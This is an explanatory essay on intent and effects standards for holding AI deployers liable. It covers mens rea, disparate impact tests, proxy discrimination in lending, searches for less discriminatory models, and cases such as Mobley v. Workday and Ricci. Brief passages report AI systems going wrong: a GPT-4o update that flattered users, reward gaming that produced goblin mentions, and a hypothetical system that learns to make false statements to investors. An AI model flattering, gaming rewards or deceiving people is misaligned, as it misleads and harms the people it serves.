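# Intent-based and effects-based standards for holding AI deployers accountable

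## What do intent and effects standards ask, and what changes when goals are learned?

Most legal systems use both intent and effects standards to decide who is liable for harm. An *intent standard* imposes liability only if a person or firm had a specified mental state, such as purpose or knowledge. For example, a firm that lies in a prospectus commits fraud, but one that makes an honest mistake does not, even if investors lose just as much. An *effects standard* imposes liability for the effects of conduct, whatever the person or firm intended, but usually lets them defend the conduct as justified. Parts of competition law and part of European discrimination law use effects standards.

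Both kinds of rule were developed for human decisions. When a bank clerk turns down a loan, the clerk has a reason, and an investigator can try to find it. AI systems learn much of their behaviour from training data, so a bank that uses one can turn people down for a reason that nobody at the bank chose or even knows. The bank is the system's *deployer*, the person or firm that puts it to use, and whoever built the system is its *developer*. These are often different firms, but a developer that runs its own system is also a deployer.

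### From purpose to strict liability

Lawyers call the mental state that an offence requires *mens rea*. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute completed in 1962 and many US states have borrowed from, divides it into four grades. Civil statutes use their own wording, but the grades are useful for discussing them too. A dog owner can illustrate all four.

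Under the code, a person acts *purposely* when causing the result is that person's "conscious object", as when the owner sets the dog on a neighbour. A person acts *knowingly* when aware that the result is "practically certain" to follow, whether or not they want it. For example, the owner acts knowingly when he lets the dog out for exercise, sure that it will bite the neighbour at the gate, but would be just as happy if it did not.

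Recklessness needs less certainty. The *reckless* person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and in doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide to criminal liability for practising lawyers, gives the Californian case of Marjorie Knoller, who kept walking two powerful dogs unmuzzled through her apartment building despite repeated warnings and some thirty incidents, until a neighbour died in an attack. (The murder charge turned on California's own test, which the state's Supreme Court read as requiring awareness that one is endangering another's life.)

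A *negligent* person takes the same sort of risk without noticing it, but should have noticed. For example, the owner never checks a gate latch that any careful owner would have found broken. Awareness of the risk separates recklessness from negligence, which matters for AI because the people in charge often did not see the harm coming. Negligence is an *objective standard*, meaning that a court compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. The code requires a gross departure from that standard here too, while an ordinary civil claim requires only a lack of reasonable care.

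*Strict liability* requires no fault. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) cites the UK's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for the damage it causes, whatever the keeper's state of mind. A keeper whose tiger escapes is liable even if the locks were sound. The Model Penal Code allows little strict liability in criminal law. If the definition of an offence doesn't specify a mental state, the prosecution must normally prove at least recklessness. The exceptions are minor violations and offences in other statutes for which the legislature plainly intended strict liability.

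### What a claimant must show under an effects standard

Under an effects standard, unlike strict liability, a bad result is rarely enough to lose a case. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, sets out the EU's definition of indirect discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate impact. A neutral-looking practice is unlawful if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

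The claimant therefore needs a baseline. A refusal rate of 40% can show a disparity only when compared with the rate for other applicants, and the choice of comparison group can decide the case. In many discrimination cases, claimants use statistics to make this comparison. In a dispute over prices, the baseline is the price buyers would have paid under competition.

They must also tie the disadvantage to the practice they are challenging. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law-reform body for England and Wales, describes the usual starting point for causation as whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. That can be hard to answer when nobody knows why an AI system produced a given output, so learned behaviour causes problems for effects standards too.

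The defendant can then try to justify the practice. In a credit case, the lender might argue that it has to predict default and that its method is a proportionate way to do so. The lender's good faith doesn't matter, because the European Court of Human Rights has held that indirect discrimination "does not necessarily require a discriminatory intent". Zuiderveen Borgesius sees two weaknesses in this approach. First, the justification test is so open-ended that it is often unclear in advance whether a practice is lawful. Second, an applicant rejected by a website doesn't see the reason or other applicants' results, and so may never learn that there is a case to bring.

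### How courts find intent

Courts cannot observe mental states directly, so they infer them. *Operational Agency* (2026) points to the doctrine of "natural and probable consequences", by which judges and juries infer intent from patterns of conduct. Ignorance is not always a defence. Under the Model Penal Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe otherwise. Just Security notes that US prosecutors can also rely on *wilful blindness*, the deliberate avoidance of facts that would make one's conduct unlawful.

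In two American prosecutions that Just Security compares, shaping a business around a crime was stronger evidence of purpose than knowing about the crime and carrying on as usual. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, edited prostitution adverts to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Two officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after several official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. The government dropped that case four days into the trial.

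If the defendant is a company, a court must also decide whose state of mind counts. According to the Law Commission, a company in England is generally guilty of an offence that requires a mental state only if a court can attribute a particular individual's acts and state of mind to it. *Operational Agency* cites American scholarship on a looser approach, which assembles corporate intent from what several employees did and knew, even if none of them was individually culpable. Under either approach, a court needs someone's emails, edits or warnings as evidence.

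### Goals that nobody wrote

For much of the twentieth century, AI would have posed few problems of this kind, because developers wrote a system's rules by hand and an investigator could read them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how deep learning, the method behind most current systems, produces rules through training instead. A developer chooses an objective, which is in effect a score to improve. The training program runs examples through the model, scores the outputs and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to improve the score. After a vast number of repetitions, the weights hold whatever patterns helped to improve it. Chatbot developers then add a stage that rewards some answers and penalises others, often based on human ratings.

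A *learned goal* is an aim or tendency that a system acquired during training and that nobody wrote down as an instruction. The word "goal" need not imply that the system wants anything. The important point for liability is that the instruction people wrote, the objective that training rewarded, and the resulting behaviour can differ from one another.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case involving ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The written instruction asked for playful language, and the part OpenAI quotes doesn't mention creatures. But in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the reward meant to encourage this style was higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The model began talking about goblins, and its mentions of them also increased in training samples without the Nerdy instruction, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI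 writes that it had rewarded these mentions "unknowingly".

A more serious case came a year earlier. OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, but in April 2025 an update to its GPT-4o model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blames a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy, though some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because other results were good, and began withdrawing it three days later. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the model to flatter users, but it is less clear whether anyone consciously took the risk that it would. In a lawsuit, that could be the difference between recklessness and negligence.

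In both cases the reward was a poor stand-in for what the company wanted, a failure that researchers call goal misspecification. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the objective is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that perform well in training because they have learned a different goal that earns the same score there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

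Instructing a finished model not to discriminate may not prevent bias either. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple written instruction could remove demographic bias from hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added realistic detail, such as a company's name and a description of its culture. The instructions then stopped working, and interview rates differed by race or gender by up to 12%. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), which covers 29 models and 177 occupations, reports that models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. The training that developers use to align models with human preferences contributed to both effects, though it seems unlikely that anyone intended this combination.

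### A lender and a postcode

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay. It gathers twenty years of records on each borrower's income, debts, postcode and repayment history, but leaves out ethnicity. It trains a model solely to predict default as accurately as possible, and refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above a set threshold. Zuiderveen Borgesius uses a very similar example, in which the model learns that past borrowers from one postcode often defaulted and gives worse scores to new applicants from there. If the postcode tracks ethnic origin, it has become a *proxy*, a permitted input that carries information about a protected trait.

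Invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 2,000 of them from the postcode in question. Ethnic minorities make up 70% of applicants from that postcode and 10% of applicants from elsewhere. For simplicity, suppose also that the model rejects everyone from the postcode and approves everyone else. The lender then approves 800 of 2,200 minority applicants, about 36%, and 7,200 of the 7,800 others, about 92%. A real model weighs many inputs, so the gap would usually be smaller, but it would arise in the same way. The model has no technical fault, and it met exactly the objective the lender wanted.

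Deleting the postcode may not help, because other inputs can carry the same information. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on detecting proxies, also lists surnames and occupations. A model can also draw on inputs that no loan officer would think of. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) discusses a German study of online shoppers in which default rates varied with the customer's email provider, the time of day and whether the customer mistyped the email address. A lender who fed such details to a model would have little idea beforehand which ones tracked ethnicity. Language models do something similar with text. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that when researchers asked several language models to quote loan rates, gaps between Black and white applicants persisted after an indirect cue, such as the applicant's university, replaced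 any mention of race. The cue activated the same layers of the model as an explicit statement of race.

A second lender might pick the postcode *because* it tracks ethnicity. Its model and refusals could be identical to the first lender's. An effects standard would treat the two lenders much the same, but an intent standard might not. This difference has recently come to matter more in American credit law. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the US consumer finance regulator has removed the effects test from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) adds that neutral criteria "adopted as proxies" still count as intentional discrimination, and that the change does not affect the Fair Housing Act. The second lender's conduct clearly counts as intentional discrimination, but whether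 the first lender's does depends largely on whether anyone can *adopt* a proxy that a model learned in training.

### Where intent might lie

Someone looking for intent in the first lender's case could examine several possible sources, including the developer. Suppose an outside firm sold the lender its training software. The firm's engineers aimed for accuracy when they wrote a general procedure for fitting models to repayment records, and they may never have seen this lender's data.

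Managers at the lender, which is the deployer, asked for predictions of default and left ethnicity out, perhaps on legal advice. Their purpose was to reduce bad loans. They do not know about the 36% and the 92% unless someone has calculated those figures. If someone has, and the lender keeps the model, it knows the result, though knowing about a disparity is not the same as wanting it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* describes the choice practitioners then face between dropping the input, which reduces accuracy, and keeping it, which carries some regulatory risk. Whoever makes that choice decides deliberately whether to use the proxy. A firm therefore has a reason not to check, unless a court would treat the failure to check as wilful blindness.

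The user, here a loan officer, sees a risk score and a recommendation. The officer intends to refuse this applicant, but the reason is the applicant's apparent credit risk. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that people in this position tend to follow the computer's advice and often lack the time or skill to question it.

The remaining candidate is the system itself, but it has no legal personality, as the Law Commission points out, and nobody can sue or prosecute it. People disagree about whether a model can have intentions, and finding that it had one would not by itself make that intention the lender's.

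The same pattern appears outside lending. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system handles all its messages to investors and learns that false statements bring in more agreements. No employee reads the messages before they are sent. Under the relevant English offence, the maker of a false statement must have known it was false or been reckless about whether it was, and this test applies to the people and the company, not to the software. Investors have lost money to conduct that would be fraud if a salesman had done it, but possibly nobody has committed an offence.

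The Law Commission calls such cases "liability gaps", but notes that a gap is not automatically a defect, since much of the harm people cause each other also goes without a remedy. Others doubt that the gap is real. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) traces learned behaviour back to human choices about data, objectives and release, and finds intent where those choices made this *category* of output a foreseeable risk. On that view, the lender's intent is easy to find, but it is an intent to run a risk. In the Model Penal Code's terms, that looks more like recklessness or negligence than purpose, so a statute that forbids only purposeful discrimination would still not cover it.

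Courts and legislators could judge the lender on its results and make it justify the gap in approvals. They could keep the intent requirement and accept that some disparities will go without a remedy. Or they could adopt a third standard, either strict liability or an objective test of whether the lender took the care that a reasonable lender would. Ayres and Balkin's proposal in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* is closer to the objective test. The standard need not be the same for a refused loan as for an inflated price or a hacked computer.

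## How does disparate impact law judge a hiring or lending algorithm by its results?

The main American effects standard for discrimination dates from the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had long kept its better jobs for white employees. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned race discrimination in employment. When it took effect in 1965, the company opened those jobs to all races but required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. In the 1960 census, 34% of North Carolina's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men.

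The appeals court had allowed these requirements because it found no discriminatory purpose behind them. The Supreme Court did not dispute that finding, and noted that Duke Power even paid two-thirds of the cost of high school training for employees who lacked it. The Court still ruled unanimously for the Black employees who had sued. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

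Burger gave two main reasons. Black workers in North Carolina had gone to inferior, segregated schools, so a neutral rule about schooling preserved the effects of that discrimination. The company also had no evidence that its requirements had anything to do with the work. An executive testified that they would generally improve the workforce, but nobody had studied whether they did, and employees without diplomas were doing the same jobs satisfactorily. Employers could still use tests and prefer the better qualified, provided that a test measured "the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract".

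### The three steps

In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court made such cases harder to win. *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* required employers only to produce some evidence of a business justification and left plaintiffs to prove it inadequate. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII and required employers to prove the justification. The official summary of *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case, sets out the resulting test.

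The plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets the plaintiff treat a whole decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its elements for analysis. This rule seems to fit many learned models, which can weigh hundreds of inputs without anyone being able to say which of them caused the disparity.

The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". A model trained on a firm's records is easier to defend than Duke Power's diploma rule, because its developer has at least checked it against data. But if the model learned to predict which applicants recruiters shortlisted in the past, high accuracy shows only that it reproduces their choices, and the employer must still show that those choices relate to job performance.

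An employer that proves all this can still lose if the plaintiff shows that it refuses to adopt an alternative practice that has less disparate impact and serves its legitimate needs. Lawyers call such a practice a *less discriminatory alternative*.

Intent still affects what a successful plaintiff receives. Under Title VII, plaintiffs can recover compensatory and punitive damages only for disparate treatment, the US term for intentional discrimination. In a disparate impact case, a court can order back pay and make the employer change the practice.

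### Counting who gets through

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for similar jobs, and a screening model advances 300 from A and 180 from B. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, so the selection ratio is 18 ÷ 30 = 0.60. Since 1978, federal agencies have used a *four-fifths guideline*, under which a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of a disparity. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes such a ratio as prima facie evidence, meaning enough to require the employer to justify itself. The guideline does not bind courts, which also ask whether chance could explain the gap.

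The usual significance test assumes that group membership makes no difference, so both groups share the overall selection rate of 480 out of 2,000, or 24%. With 1,000 people in each group, the gap between their rates would still vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)), or about 0.019. The actual gap is 0.12, or about 6.3 standard errors (z ≈ 6.3). Courts have often treated two or three standard errors as enough. Under the test's assumption, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a billion times.

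The guideline and the significance test can disagree. If only 50 people from each group apply and the model advances 15 and 9, the ratio is still 0.60 but z falls to 1.4, so a small employer's figures may prove nothing. If a vendor screens a million people from each group and advances 30.0% of one and 29.8% of the other, z is about 3.1 although the ratio is above 0.99. Almost any difference can be statistically significant in a very large data set, so a court also needs to consider how big a difference matters.

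Now suppose the employer proves that its model predicts job performance, and the plaintiff produces a second model that is equally accurate but advances 270 applicants from A and 220 from B. To see how this is possible, suppose also that 300 of the applicants from A and 240 of those from B would do the job well.

| | Employer's model | Plaintiff's model |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced from group A | 300 | 270 |
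| Advanced from group B | 180 | 220 |
| Selection ratio | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| z | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Suitable applicants rejected, group A | 80 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants rejected, group B | 110 | 85 |
| Unsuitable applicants advanced | 130 | 135 |
| Total mistakes | 320 | 320 |

Both models judge 84% of applicants correctly, but they misjudge different people. The plaintiff's model narrowly meets the four-fifths guideline, though it still produces a statistically significant gap. An alternative only has to reduce the disparity while serving the employer's needs. The employer could lose at this stage if it has no good reason for refusing to switch.

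The table also shows a drawback of the plaintiff's model, which rejects twenty more suitable applicants from group A. Whether an employer may choose a model *because* of figures like these is a separate dispute that goes back to *Ricci*.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Many different models can be equally accurate, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes models that reach the same predictions by different routes from models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Disagreement about particular people makes a less discriminatory alternative possible. It is common because many applicants fall close to the cut-off, where small changes to a model can reverse the result. Training can produce these changes because developers usually leave some of it to chance, such as the order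 in which the program processes the examples. A firm can therefore train the same kind of model repeatedly on the same records, discard any version that is not accurate enough, and keep the one with the smallest disparity.

A firm could keep searching for a less discriminatory model forever, and critics of the idea have complained that nobody has said when it may stop. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stopping rule. The firm states what it costs to train one more model and how much it values a given reduction in disparity. If a training run costs $1,000 and the firm values each percentage point of reduction at $50,000, another run is worthwhile only if it is expected to reduce the gap by at least 0.02 percentage points. The firm cannot know the expected reduction exactly, so the method uses the results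 so far to calculate an upper limit on it that holds with high probability. Once that limit falls below 0.02 points, the firm can stop and show the calculation to a court.

In tests on public credit and housing data, after about 60 models, each new one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent, and in several tests the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. For models of this size, cost is a weak excuse for not searching at all. But a firm can use the method only to decide when to stop repeating one training procedure. A better alternative might use different inputs or predict something else, and Hays and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate does not cover those choices.

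Plaintiffs can struggle to prove that an alternative model is better than the defendant's. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that someone who already has the data can almost always construct a model that looks better. In the paper's extreme example, a rule selects exactly the people who turned out well in the firm's old records, and everyone who applied after the model went into use. The rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new, but it would be useless for choosing among future applicants. Developers normally guard against this by testing a model on data they held back from training, but by the time of a lawsuit, both sides may have already seen all the data. Lenders and employers also rarely learn how the people they rejected would have turned out, so nobody can fully measure either model's accuracy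 on real applicants.

Laufer and colleagues conclude that numbers alone cannot define a less discriminatory algorithm, and that courts must also ask whether a proposed model is reasonable, for example whether it is much more complicated than the original. They also prove that finding a model with less disparity at a given level of performance is computationally intractable in general. This would be a weak excuse for a defendant, because the proof concerns the hardest cases, and in their experiments random retraining sometimes reduced disparity on new data without reducing performance.

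The law is less clear about who should search for a less discriminatory alternative. Title VII refers to an alternative that the employer refuses to adopt, which suggests that someone must first offer one. Plaintiffs rarely have the training data they would need to build one, so some scholars argue that firms should have the duty to search. Regulators have also been inconsistent about how much a firm should pay for an alternative. In 2020 the US housing department stressed that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but in 2023 it wrote that some extra cost would not rule an alternative out.

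### What audits of language models measure

Many employers could now screen applicants with a general-purpose language model, without training one of their own. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen such models for racial bias and thirteen for gender bias. It adapted a method from economists, who had sent large American employers paired applications that differed in the applicant's apparent race or gender and compared the responses. Each model handled more than 24,000 paired postings.

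The direction of the bias changed over time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92 points. An OpenAI model from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no racial gap. Models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gender gap. An employer that relied on an old audit, or changed models without running a new one, could therefore be wrong even about which group was at a disadvantage.

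These gaps are small under the four-fifths guideline. If a model advanced 30% of white applicants, a gap of 2.12 points would give a ratio of about 0.93. But paired audits hold qualifications constant and vary only the signal of race or gender, so they test whether a model treats similar people differently, which is narrower than disparate impact. Duke Power's diploma rule would have passed such a test because it treated Black and white applicants without diplomas the same. To find a disparate impact, an auditor needs the real applicant pool, including the differences in schooling and work history between groups.

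*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), by researchers at the hiring software company Eightfold, compares several leading language models with the company's own model on roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. Eightfold's model was better at ranking suitable candidates above unsuitable ones, scoring 0.85 against 0.77, where 0.5 would be guesswork. Its lowest selection ratio for any racial group was 0.957, compared with at most 0.809 for the best language models. If these figures are right, an employer using one of those language models would have a more accurate and less discriminatory alternative on the market. However, Eightfold had an obvious interest in the result. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) also reports that an auditor's choices in setting up a test can affect the results about as much as demographic bias does.

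### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most closely watched American case on AI hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*, which is still before a federal court in San Francisco. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. One of its tools picks out the skills in a job advert and in an applicant's materials, then rates the match for the employer as strong, good, fair or low.

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression. His complaint says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. His lawyers argue that Morehouse College, a historically Black college listed on his CV, could have acted as a proxy for race.

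Workday first argued that it employed none of the people who had turned Mobley down. In January 2024, the court dismissed the original complaint because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, as the law firm Proskauer recounts. But the judge, Rita Lin, was uneasy about leaving vendors outside the law. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, the court asked the parties before a hearing that May whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold employers a service that screened out every graduate of historically Black colleges. In this hypothetical, the employers might not know about the screening, and the vendor would say that it was not an employer.

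In July 2024 Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of its customers because they had allegedly delegated to its software the traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* quotes Lin's concern that employers could otherwise escape liability by handing decisions to AI. The ruling therefore extends potential liability beyond the deployer to the developer. Lin also let the disparate impact claims continue but dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, since Mobley had alleged no specific facts suggesting that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. The same rejections thus supported a claim under an effects standard but not under an intent standard. Mobley may ask to restore the intent claims if evidence of intent emerges.

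The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) then allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had objected that the employers, jobs and applicants differed too much for a collective claim. Lin answered that the central question, whether Workday's system puts older applicants at a disadvantage, was the same for everyone. At this stage the court considered only whether the allegations were plausible, so it did not find that any disadvantage exists. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

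According to HR Dive (2026), Lin held on March 6, 2026 that the federal age discrimination statute allows job applicants, not just employees, to bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held the opposite, so her ruling could be reversed on appeal. Age claims are easier for employers to defend against than race claims, because an employer has to prove only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, not business necessity. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Lin held on June 22 that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters in California. She also allowed a claim that the software used proxies for disability and illness, such as gaps in a person's employment history.

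In September the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants. On November 10 Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Two companies built the three features at issue, and each customer decides whether to turn them on. Workday argues that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence its AI scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over contains no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

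Workday also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. This argument about the baseline is weak. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, put the platform's 2024 totals at more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers. With about thirteen applications for every offer, most people would get rejections from both groups of employers whether or not the software was biased. A useful test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants with the features on and off, but nobody can calculate those rates without the applicants' ages.

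Workday says that its tools assess only qualifications and that it tests them for harm to protected groups. After nearly four years of litigation, no court has decided whether the tools cause a disparity, let alone whether they are job-related or whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Judge Lin will hear the motions on March 9, 2027.

### Results without a trial

Two cases in Massachusetts ended much sooner because the defendants settled. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, Mary Louis, a Black woman who paid part of her rent with a government housing voucher, was refused a flat after the tenant-screening company SafeRent gave her a low score. She and another plaintiff argued that the scores relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent, and did not account for vouchers guaranteeing much of the rent. They said this particularly harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. They sued partly under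 the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court had held in 2015 that the Act covers disparate impact, but warned that a plaintiff must show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity.

SafeRent responded, much as Workday did, that landlords made the decisions. In 2023 the judge let the housing discrimination claims proceed. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. The company also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless an independent body had validated the score. This restriction may matter more than the money because it applies nationwide.

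Earnest, a student-loan company, paid $2.5 million in July 2025 to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general. Its lending model used the average default rate at the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to test its models, write policies for overseeing them and report back to the state. Using a college's default rate is much like using the postcode in the earlier lending example, since the lender judges applicants partly by the people around them. The state also relied on its own consumer protection law, so it could bring a similar case even now that the federal credit rules no longer include an effects test.

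Neither settlement proves that the models were discriminatory, because no judge tested the statistics and a defendant may settle to avoid legal costs or publicity. But both companies changed how they use their models without anyone having to show what their engineers intended.

### Indirect discrimination in Britain and the EU

The test for indirect discrimination in Britain's Equality Act 2010 is much like the EU definition given earlier. A claimant must also have suffered the disadvantage personally. Neither British nor EU law has a four-fifths guideline, so courts judge for themselves whether a disadvantage is large enough.

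The UK Supreme Court's 2017 decision in *Essop v Home Office* is especially helpful to people challenging opaque models. Civil servants seeking promotion had to pass a skills test, and ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the white candidates' rate, for reasons nobody knew. The court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap, as long as they could show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had failed it. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a related approach to pay in *Danfoss* (1989). It held that if employees cannot understand how a pay system works, and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

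American law also differs from British and EU law on who must address alternatives. The American test requires the plaintiff to produce the alternative model. Under British and EU law, the employer's justification has to address whether it could have achieved its aim with less harm. An employer that never looked for a better model may therefore struggle to show that its existing one was necessary, though in practice a claimant who can point to an actual alternative will have a much stronger case.

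British law also makes some allowance for lack of intent. If an employment tribunal finds that an employer discriminated indirectly without intending to, it must consider making a declaration or recommendation before it awards compensation. It can still award compensation after that, whereas an American court hearing a disparate impact case under Title VII can generally award no compensation beyond back pay and similar relief.

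## What is the case for requiring discriminatory intent, and does it fit a learned model?

The main argument for requiring intent is that if unequal results can lead to a lawsuit, employers have a reason to take race into account, since that is the simplest way to make the results more equal. New Haven, Connecticut, did something close to this in the events that led to *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2009.

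In 2003, New Haven held exams to choose new fire lieutenants and captains. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white rate, well below the four-fifths guideline. The city's rules limited promotions to the top scorers, and all ten candidates eligible for the eight vacancies were white. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. The city discarded the results, and 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed then sued for intentional discrimination.

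The Court ruled for them by five votes to four. The city had discarded the results because too many of the successful candidates were white, which made the decision one based on race, even if the city's only aim was to avoid a disparate impact case. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would otherwise lose such a case. The pass rates alone did not meet this standard. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative.

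After the city had been sued for discarding the exam scores, Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, sued it over their use, arguing that it gave too much weight to the written part. In 2011 a federal appeals court let his disparate impact claim go ahead.

### The Justice Department's argument

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the majority in *Ricci* but warned that the Court had only postponed the harder question of whether disparate impact law is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, addressed that question on 9 June 2026 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had asked whether its approach to disparate impact was constitutional, and the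 office replied that it was not.

The argument for requiring intent starts from the premise that government may not treat people differently by race without an exceptionally strong justification, and may not push private employers into doing so on its behalf. Almost every job requirement affects some group more than others, so the EEOC's approach puts almost every employer at risk of liability. An employer can defend itself with a study showing that its selection methods are valid, but federal guidelines list between 19 and 34 "essential" items to document, depending on the type of study. A small firm could reasonably decide that it is cheaper to adjust its hiring until selection rates are similar across groups. The people denied jobs as a result have suffered the discrimination Title VII was supposed to prevent, and they may never find out, since no firm would announce such a policy.

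Following Scalia's suggestion, the office would keep disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination that plaintiffs cannot prove directly. Suppose an employer's rule excludes far more Black applicants than white ones, serves no plausible business purpose, and has an obvious replacement that would work just as well. If the employer still refuses to change the rule, the most likely explanation is that it wants to exclude Black applicants. A court could then hold it liable without evidence of what any manager was thinking. But if the rule has an ordinary business explanation, the inference fails, and on this theory the claim should fail too.

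To bring the law into line with this theory, the Office of Legal Counsel proposes three changes to the three-step test. First, the business defence would become much easier, because an employer would only have to show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose. Courts would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and high school graduation requirements are job-related. Second, the causation requirement would become stricter, so plaintiffs would have to show, from their first court filing onwards, that a specific practice caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or another part of the hiring process. Third, plaintiffs would have to prove that their alternative is equally effective, including on cost, and the employer would win if that were reasonably debatable.

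The easier defence is the hardest of these to reconcile with the statute. Under *Wards Cove*, which Congress partly overrode in 1991, a practice had to serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way", and the office's standard looks even lower. The presumption also covers high school diploma and aptitude test requirements, which the Court struck down in *Griggs*. The office replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of deliberate discrimination, since Duke Power imposed its new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect, but the Court did not rely on that suspicion.

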